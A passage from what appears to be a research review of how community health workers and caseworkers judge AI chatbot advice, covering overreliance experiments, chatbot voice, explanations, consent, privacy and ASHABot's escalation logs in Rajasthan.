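Each ASHA judged four replies, one in each voice, and said whether she would follow the advice and why. This gave 244 judgements in total. About half the replies were wrong. Half the questions, such as when to give a vaccine, were clear and had a set answer in the ASHAs' training. The others were ambiguous because the official answer was hard to carry out. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a clinic but her family objects. According to the training material, the ASHA should keep counselling the family. The wrong reply advised her to stop.

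Besides overreliance, Wadhwa and colleagues measured *overall trust*, the share of all advice that the ASHAs would follow, and *appropriate trust*, the share of correct advice that they would follow. *Calibrated trust* is appropriate trust minus overreliance.

On the clear questions, the ASHAs would follow 84.7 per cent of correct advice and 58.7 per cent of wrong advice, a calibrated trust of 26 points. On the ambiguous questions, they would follow 61.7 per cent of wrong advice, and calibrated trust was 23.8 points. The ASHAs could therefore tell correct advice from wrong advice to some extent, but would still have acted on more than half of the wrong advice. The difference between the two kinds of question is too small to mean much. They accepted 37 of the 63 wrong replies to clear questions and 37 of the 60 wrong replies to ambiguous ones.

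The voice made a much larger difference. The counts in this table follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Voice | Correct advice followed (clear) | Wrong advice followed (clear) | Correct advice followed (ambiguous) | Wrong advice followed (ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Majority | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
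| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

The ASHAs accepted a wrong reply in 34 of 36 cases when it came as a story about a colleague, but in only 2 of 25 when it came from the health department. They followed the department's correct advice about as readily as anyone else's, so they were not simply more suspicious of everything it told them.

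The individual percentages are imprecise, since one more ASHA accepting wrong advice from the health department would have doubled the 9.1 per cent. Calibrated trust in the peer-story chatbot was −15 points on the clear questions, but that figure reflects three refusals of correct advice and two of wrong advice. It is better read as a sign that the ASHAs did not distinguish correct advice from wrong than as a preference for wrong advice. The difference between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

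In interviews, ASHAs said that the peer-story chatbot felt like a colleague agreeing with them. One said she gave "a quick yes" because it was something she did every day. Another had never heard the chatbot's false statement about the measles and rubella vaccine before, but she accepted it because a colleague from her own health centre had supposedly given the same advice. She thought it might be an update she had missed. The official voice made some women more careful. One who already knew the right answer said of the formal reply, "I slowed down and compared. That's how I saw the mistake."

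Her comment also suggests a limit to the finding. All the questions came from topics in the ASHAs' training, so they could compare a supposed guideline with what they had learned. They could not do this with a guideline they had never seen, and people often consult a chatbot because they do not know the answer. The health department's name might then make a wrong answer more convincing, but the experiment did not test this.

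The ambiguous questions raise a different difficulty, because the answer key follows the training manual. An ASHA who says she would stop counselling a hostile family counts as overreliant if the chatbot has just told her to stop, even though she may know that the family will shut her out altogether if she carries on. One participant said that she sometimes could not press families about where to give birth because they did not want her involved. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a colleague's account usually serves ASHAs well, since colleagues know what families will accept. They worry that a chatbot can imitate a colleague without being answerable to anyone as a colleague would be.

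The ASHAs liked the health-department chatbot, which had an official voice, least. When each of them compared the four chatbots in pairs, the peer-story chatbot won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the health-department chatbot won 11. Some women said that they would feel judged if they asked an official chatbot about menstruation or contraception. One had stopped asking her supervisor about mistakes after he scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. Giving every health chatbot an official voice is the obvious way to get ASHAs to question its answers carefully, but it would be of limited use if they then avoided asking it anything.

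Wadhwa and colleagues propose that a chatbot sound like a colleague while an ASHA is exploring a topic, then switch to an official voice and cite the guideline when she is about to give a dose or make a referral. They also suggest combining a story about a colleague with the guideline in one message. They tested neither idea. Such stories persuaded almost everyone, so a combined message could be as persuasive as the story without prompting the caution that the official voice produced.

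### Whether overreliance or underreliance is worse

The two research teams disagree about which mistake deserves more attention. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that as chatbots improve, the much larger problem will be that caseworkers don't use correct suggestions. Wadhwa and colleagues focus on overreliance because an ASHA who acts on wrong advice may give a wrong dose. They argue that if she rejects correct advice, she falls back on her training, her supervisor and her colleagues, so the patient is no worse off than before the chatbot existed.

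The disagreement is partly about how well intermediaries do without the AI. On hard questions, caseworkers who relied on their own knowledge were wrong more than three times out of four, so those who ignored a correct suggestion usually gave a wrong answer. An ASHA with no phone signal and no nurse nearby may also have little else to rely on. If she underrelies on the chatbot and rejects its correct advice to send a pregnant woman with dangerously high blood pressure to hospital, the woman could die.

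The chatbot's accuracy matters too. This table shows what would happen to 1,000 replies if ASHAs in ordinary work behaved as they did on the clear questions, following 58.7 per cent of wrong advice and rejecting 15.3 per cent of correct advice.

| Chatbot accuracy | Wrong replies followed | Correct replies rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 294 | 77 |
| 90% | 59 | 138 |
| 97% | 18 | 148 |

When the chatbot is wrong half the time, as in the experiment, overreliance is much more common than underreliance. At 90 per cent accuracy, underreliance is more than twice as common as overreliance, and at 97 per cent it is about eight times as common. Overreliance would still do more damage overall if each case were harmful enough, which is plausible for drug doses but less so for reminders about vaccination dates. An ASHA who rejects a correct reply may still do the right thing for her own reasons.

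The rates might well change if errors became rarer. An ASHA who has received a hundred good answers may stop checking new ones. In Los Angeles, caseworkers agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots at similar rates, which suggests that this effect could be small over a single test. But the test had only 45 questions, so it cannot show what happens over months.

### Health workers' answers with ChatGPT in Lagos

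*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that health workers in Lagos, Nigeria, wrote with and without ChatGPT-3.5, a free model that is now several generations old. The researchers collected the answers in March 2024, but the paper did not appear until November 2026.

The participants were 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers, most of whom held a diploma. Each answered 15 questions that women had asked at a health event, about pregnancy, newborn babies, contraception and sexually transmitted infections. They answered first with their usual sources, excluding LLMs, and then again with ChatGPT. Three doctors and a nurse rated all 1,080 answers on a scale from 1 to 5 without being told which had been produced with ChatGPT.

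The raters scored the ChatGPT-aided answers higher on all six criteria. The median scores for completeness and empathy rose from 3 to 4. The median scores for accuracy and safety were 4 with and without ChatGPT, but the aided answers received more scores at the top of the scale. Community health extension workers and nurses improved most, and their median scores with ChatGPT came close to the doctors'.

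These results are encouraging about the quality of the advice, but they show little about whether the workers caught ChatGPT's mistakes. That would require knowing which replies were wrong and whether the workers corrected them. The participants uploaded screenshots of their ChatGPT conversations, which could have allowed this comparison, but Munnee and colleagues do not report one. They also did not tell the raters to look specifically for invented facts. The raters agreed least about safety, the criterion that matters most here.

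The order of the tasks may also have affected the scores. Everyone wrote the unaided answers first, so they had already thought about each question by the time they used ChatGPT. The raters may have guessed which answers were aided, since those were 60 per cent longer. mDoc, a Lagos company that offers AI-supported health coaching, ran the study as part of its plans to use LLMs in its own work.

A survey of the participants gives more direct evidence on whether they recognised errors. It asked whether they had sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT's replies, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Doctors and nurses gave a median answer of 2.5. Community health extension workers gave a median of 1, even though they had rated the questions as harder than the others did. The least trained group therefore reported the least disagreement, as one would expect if they were less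 able to spot ChatGPT's errors. But ChatGPT may have made few mistakes on these common questions, and the doctors may have objected to matters of style.

Eight women from mDoc's membership also compared 128 pairs of answers, as patients might. They trusted the aided answer more in 60 per cent of comparisons, and in 70 per cent when a community health extension worker had written it. They found the aided answers easier to understand, although the language scored as more difficult on a standard readability formula. The women could not check the medical content, and six of the eight had a university degree. Their preference suggests that an AI-aided answer can gain the affected person's trust through qualities such as length and tone, which would make her less likely to question it if it were wrong.

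### Explanations, warnings and sources

One way software might help workers who cannot judge an answer by themselves is to explain how the AI reached it. But ASHAs have often misread even simple explanations, and *We Are Tired of Explaining* concludes that developers are giving health workers tools whose failures the workers are not equipped to identify.

Workers might understand an explanation better if they can explore it themselves. Wadhwa and colleagues mention a 2024 study of such explanations with Indian health workers, by Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, and earlier research on simpler explanations. In their account, health workers valued the AI's output because it lent authority to their own advice, even when they found the explanation unclear. It is reasonable for a health worker to want that authority when a family doubts her, but this motive is a poor sign for catching errors, because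 an explanation she shows a patient as proof will be just as useful to her when the output is wrong.

Another option is to quote the rule itself. Nava's chatbot shows caseworkers passages from the official policy documents beneath its answer. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment, whose suggestions had no such passages, might have caught more errors with them, but they would have needed the time and motivation to read them. Gosciak and colleagues note that citations can make people trust an answer more, and they are testing whether citations also make caseworkers more accurate. Until those results are in, it is unclear whether citations increase or reduce overreliance.

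Warnings and confidence scores have known drawbacks. A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes can also make people less likely to accept its correct answers, and overall there is little evidence that such warnings work. A score showing how certain the software is could direct a caseworker's attention to doubtful answers. But it will do little good when the software and the caseworker tend to get the same questions wrong, and errors the software is confident about will still get high scores.

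Slowing people down may be more promising. Wadhwa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts such as "are you sure?" reduced overreliance, and they think the official voice worked in a similar way. But an ASHA who sees the same prompt thirty times a day will probably learn to tap through it, and none of the experiments with health workers or caseworkers lasted long enough to test this.

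### From test questions to real clients

Experiments have an advantage over observing people at work because the right answers are known beforehand. Researchers can also give many people the same reply and change a single feature, such as the chatbot's voice. An operating organisation could test its own staff this way before introducing a tool. Having a few dozen workers review a set of answers, some of them wrong, would give a rough estimate of the share of errors they catch, which most organisations lack when they name a human overseer.

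However, intermediaries are unlikely to catch wrong answers at the same rate at work as in a test. The caseworkers in Los Angeles started with a clearly worded question and a card whose facts were all correct. A real client may mention halfway through a conversation that her brother has moved in, without realising that it affects her benefits. The caseworker has to notice that this matters and describe it properly to the chatbot. When the researchers gave Nava's chatbot 89 of the questions without the multiple-choice options, its accuracy fell from 85 to 76 per cent, often because its answers focused on irrelevant details. Conversations with clients could lower its accuracy further.

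The ASHAs had even less to do. They looked at a picture of someone else's question and said yes or no. They could not ask the chatbot to clarify, and no one would fall ill if they were wrong. An ASHA who said she would follow a strange piece of advice might still phone a colleague before acting on it, as many ASHAs in the study said they usually did when unsure. In that case the experiment overstates the danger. It could also understate the danger, because she judged the replies in a quiet session with a researcher, while at work she might read them in a courtyard with a baby crying and a mother-in-law waiting for an answer.

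In none of the three studies could the affected person object to an answer. The client in the Los Angeles test was only described on a card, and the patient in Rajasthan only in a line of a question. The women in Lagos chose between finished answers and could not say that an answer was based on a misunderstanding of their situation. These experiments therefore measure only what the intermediary catches alone. A more realistic test would have an actor play the client, as medical schools do with patients, and reveal some facts only when asked. Researchers could then count how many errors the caseworker found before explaining the answer to the client, and how many more were found because the client disagreed with the explanation.

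## Interviews and observation with workers and the people they serve

The ASHAs in the Rajasthan experiment would have followed more than half of the wrong advice they saw. Interviews help explain such results, because workers can describe how they think a tool works, what they would do if they doubted it, and what they would tell the patient. But interviews record what people expect to do, which may differ a good deal from what they do. Interviews also can't show how often a tool or its operator is wrong.

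### How ASHAs expected to handle a wrong diagnosis

Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *It cannot do all of my work*, interviewed 21 ASHAs in western Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, between June and August 2020. They did the interviews by telephone because of the pandemic. Before the call, each ASHA watched a short Hindi video in which a health worker points her phone at a sick baby and a fictional app diagnoses pneumonia. The worker tells the mother that the app works most of the time and makes few errors. Eight ASHAs saw a version in which the mother is delighted with the app and 13 saw one in which she distrusts it, but the two groups gave similar answers.

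None of the ASHAs knew what artificial intelligence was, though most had some idea of how the app might work. Nine thought the camera looked for symptoms such as slow breathing, and ten compared the app's method with their own way of examining a child. Some went well beyond what the video had shown and supposed that an app that could recognise pneumonia could also recognise cancer, hunger or problems in pregnancy. A worker who believes this might well use a tool on patients it was never designed for.

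Seventeen of the 21 said they would trust the app, and six would believe it over their own diagnosis. Yet 15 were confident they would know when it was wrong, and only one considered that she might not. Okolo and colleagues thought it more likely that many would accept the app's mistakes, and the later experiment in Rajasthan supports this view.

The ASHAs usually planned to scan the baby again if a result looked suspicious. This makes sense if the first picture was blurred. However, many said they would repeat the scan until the result matched their own opinion, in which case the app could simply confirm what they already believed. Suppose an app recognises pneumonia in 80 per cent of scans of babies who have it, and its mistakes on repeated scans are independent. If an ASHA wrongly believes that a baby with pneumonia is well, and scans up to three times to get the result she expects, she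 will get it in 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent if she scans only once.

Some of the ASHAs' answers suggest that they expected to bear the consequences of a wrong result themselves, though Okolo and colleagues did not ask whom they would blame. One feared that families would stop trusting her if she and the app disagreed, and that telling them the machine was at fault would only annoy them. Three said they would hide a malfunction or disagreement from the patient. One of them planned to say that she suddenly felt ill and would come back later.

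This would be understandable, since an ASHA needs her neighbours' trust for all her other work. But the mother would lose the one sign that the diagnosis was in doubt, and with it her reason to ask for a second opinion. Ten ASHAs did say that if a child seemed seriously ill, they would stop trying to fix the app and go to the hospital, which is a useful safeguard but depends on the child looking ill.

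Few of these plans would help the next patient. Ten ASHAs were willing to enter a correction into the app, but five were not, one of whom said it would add to her workload. If a worker keeps rescanning until she is satisfied and records only the last result, the developer may never find out that the earlier results were wrong.

### Tools that workers like

In *If it is easy to understand then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied whether explanations would help by interviewing community health workers in rural India who had tried a prototype that predicts jaundice in newborns and explains its predictions. Jaundice is a yellowing of the skin that is common in newborns and occasionally dangerous. The workers struggled to understand the explanations but strongly preferred to have them. They thought explanations would teach them new skills and increase patients' trust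 in the tool and in the workers.

The workers want explanations, but that isn't evidence that explanations help them catch errors. Explanations can still be useful for teaching, but only if the worker understands them correctly.

Satisfaction with a chatbot is similarly hard to interpret. In October 2021, India finished introducing a vaccine nationwide against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. The pandemic had forced much of the training online, and field staff found that many ANMs did not know enough about the new vaccine. John Snow India, a health consultancy that supported the government's rollout, offered them a WhatsApp chatbot. An ANM types a few keywords, and the chatbot returns a detailed answer that contains them. The intermediary here is the ANM rather than the ASHA.

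In *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*, Kaur, Ray and colleagues (2026) evaluated the chatbot in four Indian states in September 2024. They interviewed 36 officials, doctors and project staff and held 16 group discussions with 74 auxiliary nurse midwives (ANMs). The ANMs filled in a short survey before each discussion so that they would not influence one another's ratings. Most found the chatbot easy to use and rated its answers highly for completeness and usefulness. They had difficulty typing in regional languages, and the chatbot gave little guidance on children who had dropped out of the vaccination schedule or never started it.

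That gap matters because an ANM can look up the normal schedule on a chart but may well need advice about a child who has missed two doses. The high ratings are weaker evidence because many ANMs may not have known enough to judge the answers. Several members of the research team also worked for John Snow India, which chose study sites partly based on where it already had a presence.

*Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers* (Hodges, Crissman and colleagues, 2025) examines how health workers in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria used AI on smartphones. It identifies opportunities to improve diagnosis and fill gaps in supervision in places where a community health worker may be a patient's only contact with the health service. It also recommends that organisations pay and train these workers properly and adapt the tools to local conditions. But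 an organisation that uses a tool instead of a supervisor removes one of the few people who could catch the tool's mistakes.

### What ASHAs said and what they did

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) compared interviews with observed behaviour among 20 ASHAs in 12 villages in southern Rajasthan. At the start of each visit, a member of a partner charity handed the ASHA a phone and told her that a woman wanted advice. The caller was an actor following a script, playing either a woman who wanted to delay her next pregnancy or one who had four daughters and a family that wanted a son. The researchers asked for the ASHA's consent after the call and offered to delete the recording if she refused. They then interviewed her and let her try a possible training tool, an AI chatbot that played a similar caller.

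One ASHA told the caller, who had a nine-month-old baby, that there was no harm in becoming pregnant again, and gave the same answer when asked a second time. In the interview shortly after this mistake, she correctly explained the risks of having children too close together. A researcher who had only interviewed her would have concluded that she could catch the same mistake in a chatbot's advice.

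In the calls, ASHAs also varied in how they responded when an affected person raised a valid objection. The caller who wanted to delay pregnancy had heard that Antara, a contraceptive injection, could disturb a woman's periods. This is a well-known side effect, but one ASHA assured her, "No, nothing like that will happen." Others acknowledged the effect and discussed alternatives.

Another caller asked who would look after her children while she recovered from sterilisation. The ASHA first suggested that this was not a problem. When the caller asked whether that meant she did not need to rest, the ASHA said she did, and then said recovery could take up to a month. Across the study, ASHAs gave recovery times from eight days to two months, and none said she was unsure. This caller got a more useful answer by asking a second question, but she was an actor who had been instructed to persist.

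No AI was involved in these calls, and an unexpected call from a stranger is not much like a home visit. Several ASHAs also seemed to think the government was assessing them, which may have made them more cautious or more eager to give a definite answer. Even so, the study suggests that an intermediary may not pass a patient's doubts on to an AI, because an ASHA who dismisses a worry about side effects will not type it into a chatbot.

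Interviews are more reliable on practical obstacles, which workers know firsthand. Nineteen of the 20 ASHAs had heard of ASHA Saheli, a chatbot that answers their medical questions, but none had used it in the past month. One blamed her workload, and another said she could not afford to use WhatsApp to give people information. Ramjee and colleagues' interviews about ASHABot belong with that deployment's records, which show how workers used such a chatbot.

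### Poor pictures and recordings

Some tools rely on a picture or recording that the worker makes, so an error can occur before the software analyses it. In an early study of such a tool, Beede and colleagues (2020) examined how nurses in Thailand worked with Google's AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. According to Okolo and colleagues, the study revealed problems that arose when a tool moved from a well-equipped laboratory to clinics with few resources. They also cite it to argue that new AI tools add to health workers' load even when they are meant to reduce it.

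Poor recordings can be common even when researchers supervise the work. *Towards Automating Retinoscopy for Refractive Error Diagnosis* (2022) describes a smartphone system that films light reflected from the eye to work out whether a person needs glasses. The researchers fixed the distance, the room's brightness and the width of the beam, but still had to discard about 27 per cent of the videos because they were blurred, they were taken from the wrong distance, or the patient's pupils were too small.

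A research project that discards a video loses a data point, but the consequences for a patient depend on when someone notices the problem. If the phone warns the worker immediately, she can film again while the patient is still there. If a technician rejects the video the next day, the patient may have to travel again and lose another day's wages, and some patients will not return. If nobody notices, the software may produce an ordinary-looking result from a bad video, and the patient can't detect this because she does not know what a good video looks like.

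The retinoscopy team planned to have the phone check distance and sharpness during filming and warn the worker if the light moved too quickly. Such checks would catch many errors when they are easiest to fix. But a patient whose pupils are too small will fail the check however carefully the worker holds the phone. She needs another way to have her eyes tested, because the quality check would otherwise exclude her.

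A worker also has to know what to change before she tries again. Partnership on AI's *Studying AI Explanations to Improve Healthcare for Underserved Communities* describes a screen for technicians who record the heart's electrical activity. When the software predicts that a recording is of poor quality, the screen highlights the part that most influenced the prediction. The researchers designed a long-term study to find out whether the highlighting helps technicians make better recordings. This is worth testing before anyone relies on it, because health workers have misread other AI explanations.

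India is now introducing a video tool for measuring newborns. ASHAs must visit each baby six times in its first 42 days, carrying scales and measuring equipment, sometimes up several flights of stairs. Wadhwani AI's *Simplifying Newborn Anthropometry One Smartphone Video at a Time* describes Shishu Maapan, an app the Indian organisation built to replace this equipment. The parents undress the baby and lay it in position, the ASHA films it, and the software estimates its weight, length, and head and chest circumference. The app works offline and on older phones.

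Wadhwani AI started with 44 ASHAs in Daman, on India's west coast, in June 2024. Its *People Impacted through Shishu Maapan* now lists more than 635 trained ASHAs and more than 3,600 measured newborns. Andhra Pradesh's government plans to collect videos and measurements of 1,000 newborns and will expand the system if the pilot goes well, according to *Andhra to leverage AI for neonatal care* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

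The older method has faults too. *NurtureNet* (2024), which presents a model for measuring newborns from smartphone video, describes health workers hanging a baby in a cloth from a spring balance marked only every 100 grams. A panicked mother may support the baby from below, which lowers the reading. The model's own weight estimates were off by an average of 114.3 grams. An overestimate of that size would put a 2,450-gram baby at about 2,564 grams, above the 2,500-gram cutoff commonly used to define low birth weight.

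The two kinds of error may be similar in size, but one is easier for people in the room to notice. An ASHA can see the mother's hand under the baby and ask her to move it, but she has no comparable way to see that a camera angle has added 114 grams. Wadhwani AI describes the measurements as "tamper-proof", which would prevent a tired worker from inventing a number. Depending on how the app is built, it could also prevent an experienced worker from correcting an obviously wrong one. Weighing a random sample of babies on ordinary scales as well would be an inexpensive way for the operating organisation to find errors that neither the ASHA nor the parents could see.

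Some patients screened with Swaasa, an app that analyses coughs, also have a doctor check the result. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes its use on a medical van run by the charity Child Survival India. The operator asks about symptoms and has the patient cough three or four times into the phone. A doctor reviews the app's report and orders tests, and patients with a high risk of tuberculosis go to the district hospital for a sputum test and chest scan. The hospital can therefore correct a false alarm. But if a poor recording makes a sick patient appear healthy, the patient gets those tests only if the doctor suspects tuberculosis for other reasons.

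### What patients tell the worker

None of the studies of Indian health workers described above interviewed patients. Okolo and colleagues asked ASHAs how families would react, Sehgal and colleagues used an actor, and Kaur and colleagues spoke to health workers, officials and project staff. The women in Lagos who compared written answers gave their own views, but not about their own care.

*Designing Beyond Language* also offers indirect evidence. Its researchers interviewed 14 navigators who help Spanish-speaking patients in the United States and showed them six illustrated stories about patients and AI tools. They chose navigators partly because they feared taking information from a vulnerable group and giving little in return. Patients might also have hesitated to tell an outsider about sensitive experiences. These are good reasons for starting with navigators, but navigators can report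 only what they have seen or what patients have told them.

Several navigators said that patients rarely contradict a professional. Patients treat both the doctor and the interpreter as authorities, nod throughout the appointment, and admit afterwards that they did not understand. One navigator had made it part of her job to prompt them, for instance by reminding a patient during the appointment about a question the patient had wanted to ask. At her clinic, interpreters had to translate word for word and could not intervene when they noticed a misunderstanding, although they were among the people best placed to catch one.

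Patients may also give the answer they think the professional wants. Doctors in the United States recommend that babies sleep in cribs, so families who share a bed with their baby often say they use a crib. The navigator would ask the doctor what a family should bear in mind if they did share a bed, so the family got safety advice without having to admit to sharing a bed or contradict the doctor. A health worker could ask a chatbot the same kind of question, but only if she knew or guessed that the family's answer was untrue. If she entered only "crib", the chatbot would have no basis for giving the right advice.

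Language can hide misunderstandings too. Some patients from Guatemala speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al but ask for a Spanish interpreter because Spanish interpreters are easier to get. A computer system would record their preferred language as Spanish, and even a perfect AI translation into Spanish could leave them confused.

The navigators did see ways AI could help. One thought patients might tell a chatbot about an embarrassing condition more readily than they would tell a person. Another imagined a screen that detects and explains medical jargon during appointments, so that patients wouldn't have to interrupt the doctor or admit they were confused, which can keep them silent. Patients who can't read would need the explanation spoken aloud.

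### Privacy, disclosure and refusal

The ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh and the patients whom the navigators described worried more about sharing identifying and contact details than health information. Most ASHAs did not consider health information sensitive, especially a baby's. They were more concerned about telephone numbers, addresses and Aadhaar numbers, and one recalled fraudsters using such details to take money from other ASHAs' accounts. The navigators said that most patients would share symptoms but not a social security number or address. Some families avoided even applying for a driving licence because they feared that immigration officials would find them.

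This fear can affect the quality of advice. Some navigators told clients they could leave questions unanswered, and many clients then gave only the most basic information. That protects the client, but it may leave out a fact that would have changed the answer. Navigators disagreed about how common these worries were. One who worked with families who had trouble reading even Spanish thought those families seldom considered privacy.

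A worker's phone may be less private than she or the patient assumes. Of the 17 ASHAs in Uttar Pradesh who used smartphones, 12 shared them with their families. One sometimes left hers at home for her husband, who read her work messages, and another's children had accidentally deleted health reports. Shishu Maapan does not store videos on the ASHA's phone, because many parents are uneasy about having their newborns filmed. This should reduce the risk from shared phones, but parents still need to know where the videos go.

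Whether people know that an AI is involved depends largely on the worker. In the video that Okolo and colleagues showed, the ASHA tells the mother about the app before using it, and in one version the mother distrusts the result and decides to take her baby to a doctor. The video was scripted, and these interviews do not show how often real workers tell people they are using AI. Some ASHAs thought parents had a right to see the app's data about their child. Six thought parents did not need it, since many could not read or had no smartphone and only wanted to know whether the baby was healthy.

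To help an ASHA obtain consent, Shishu Maapan can read the request aloud in Hindi or English, the two languages the app supported when Wadhwani AI described it. This helps a mother who can't read, but she may still not be free to refuse. The app's main attraction is that ASHAs no longer have to carry scales. If an ASHA has left hers behind, a mother who objects to the video may have to choose between accepting it and having her baby go unmeasured. Real consent would require the health service to keep scales available and the ASHA to mention them, whether or not the law requires her to.

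People can also encounter an AI that was not meant for them. After trying the training chatbot in Rajasthan, two ASHAs wanted to play its recorded voice to relatives who opposed family planning. ASHAs are paid for each sterilisation case they support, so the voice might sound impartial while the person playing it had a financial interest in the outcome. Sehgal and colleagues recommend keeping the chatbot for practice. They say any use with families would need separate arrangements for disclosure and consent, and the woman must be able to refuse. Refusing may be difficult for a woman who will need the same ASHA's help when her next child is born.

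## Deployments that record how doubtful cases are passed upward

Logs of a chatbot in daily use show how many questions reached a supervisor, who replied and how long the reply took, whereas in an interview an ASHA can only say that she would phone her supervisor about a doubtful answer. The most detailed logs come from ASHABot in Rajasthan. A British advice charity and a group of organisations in Los Angeles have released shorter accounts. All of these deployments concern health or benefits advice rather than banking.

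### Four ways to arrange a second check

Suppose a health worker asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a one-year-old, and the chatbot states an outdated dose without expressing doubt. Whether anyone catches the error depends on how the organisation operating the chatbot has arranged for someone else to check its answers.

- *The AI passes on what it cannot answer.* The software searches its approved documents. If it finds nothing, it sends the question to supervisors and later relays their reply. Here it has found a dose, so it answers the health worker directly and no supervisor sees the exchange.
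- *The worker decides when to ask.* The health worker reads the answer, and perhaps the passage it came from. She phones her supervisor if the dose looks odd to her, and otherwise gives the medicine.
- *A supervisor approves every answer first.* The software sends its draft to a supervisor, who approves, edits or rejects it. The health worker sees the dose only after that.
- *Staff check a sample afterwards.* The health worker gets the answer at once. Days or weeks later, a doctor reads some of the logged conversations, which may or may not include this one.

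| Design | What sets off the check | Delay for the worker | Can it catch a confident error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes on what it cannot answer | The software finds no answer | None if the AI answers; otherwise hours or days | No |
| Worker decides when to ask | The worker has a doubt | None, unless she asks | Only if the worker doubts the answer |
| Supervisor approves every answer | Every question | Minutes or hours each time | Yes, if the supervisor reads carefully and knows better |
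| Staff check a sample | Random or deliberate selection | None | Yes, within the sample, but often after the client has acted |

An organisation can combine these designs. ASHABot forwarded the questions it could not answer, its trainers told ASHAs to consult an ANM when unsure, and project staff monitored the conversations. None of the four designs lets the child's mother start a check herself. She would need to persuade the health worker to ask again, or have a way to complain without going through the health worker.

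### ASHABot's 107 days in Salumbar

ASHABot's developers started from software they had built for an eye hospital, where a doctor or coordinator checked every answer. ANMs have less training than doctors and little spare time, so Ramjee and colleagues had ASHABot forward to them only the questions it could not answer. The ASHA would get a reply once at least three ANMs agreed.

Twenty ASHAs and 15 ANMs in Salumbar, a district of Rajasthan, used the bot for 107 days between May and August 2024. A field worker from Khushi Baby first trained them in small groups for about 15 minutes. He warned the ASHAs that the bot could be wrong and encouraged them to report any mistakes.

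The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. One woman sent nearly a third of them, and two sent none. More than half of the messages were taps on follow-up questions that the bot had suggested, so the total reflects the bot's prompting as well as what the ASHAs needed to know. Without small talk and messages lost to a software fault, 1,612 clinical questions remain.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Clinical questions from ASHAs | 1,612 |
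| Questions the bot answered itself | 1,348 |
| Questions it could not answer and forwarded | 264 |
| Prompts it sent to ANMs about these questions | 6,915 |
| Prompts the ANMs accepted | 1,491 |
| Messages the ANMs sent in reply | 788 |
| Questions that received a consensus answer | 19 |

The bot first asked each ANM whether she would take a question. ANMs accepted 22 per cent of these prompts and often did not answer the questions they had accepted. Each ANM received an average of 461 prompts about only 264 questions, so the bot must often have asked the same woman about the same question more than once.

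The average question received 2.28 answers, and only 7 per cent of the forwarded questions got a consensus reply. Those replies took 58.6 hours on average, although a few very slow ones probably raised that figure. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the bot's message.

ASHAs dealt with the unanswered questions in different ways. One had accidentally given infants too much iron syrup and asked the bot what to do. When it could not answer, she asked a Community Health Officer (a nursing graduate who supervises ANMs), who reassured her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another ASHA asked three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme. She got no answer and sent her patients to the two hospitals she already knew.

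The forwarding system failed most of the time, but these women knew that they had no answer and could look for one.

### Why the ANMs did not answer

Most ANMs saw no benefit in answering, financial or otherwise. The prompts added work to a job that already covered several villages, and some ANMs thought the questions were too basic. One asked why experienced ASHAs were sending "so many silly questions about pregnancy and vaccinations". ASHAs had told the researchers that they avoided asking ANMs simple questions because they expected this reaction.

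Some ANMs were also afraid to reveal what they did not know. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," one said, although the bot relayed replies to ASHAs without naming the ANMs. Most preferred ignoring a question to replying "I don't know". The operating organisation therefore could not tell from the log whether an ANM who did not reply was busy or needed training herself.

Other questions left out something the ANM needed to know. One ASHA asked for a dose without saying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn. Another asked how long a pregnant woman could safely walk, and the ANM did not answer because a woman with a high-risk pregnancy may need bed rest. The ANM could have asked about the pregnancy in person, but the bot gave her no way to send a question back to the ASHA.

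Faulty transcription made this worse. When the software turned BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, into "BCC", an ANM assumed it was a vaccine she had never heard of and ignored the question. The bot attached the ASHA's recording, which sometimes cleared up such mistakes. ANMs who listened to one recording realised that a question transcribed as being about a devotional song was about weight. But many ANMs were reluctant to play recordings in public.

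The ANMs also learned little from answering. The bot thanked them in the same way whether they answered correctly, answered wrongly or wrote that they did not know. The ANMs asked for feedback, or at least to see what other ANMs had replied. Ramjee and colleagues suggest limiting the number of questions each ANM receives per day, finding ways to motivate ANMs, and letting ASHAs reword unclear questions before the bot forwards them.

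The eye hospital's results show that experts will answer under different conditions. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment…* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) reports on 318 cataract patients and attendants, usually relatives, who used CataractBot in Bangalore for 24 weeks. The bot answered within seconds and marked its answer as unverified. It then asked the patient's surgeon, or, for practical questions, a coordinator, whether the answer was accurate and complete. If the surgeon did not respond within three hours, the bot also asked a second doctor.

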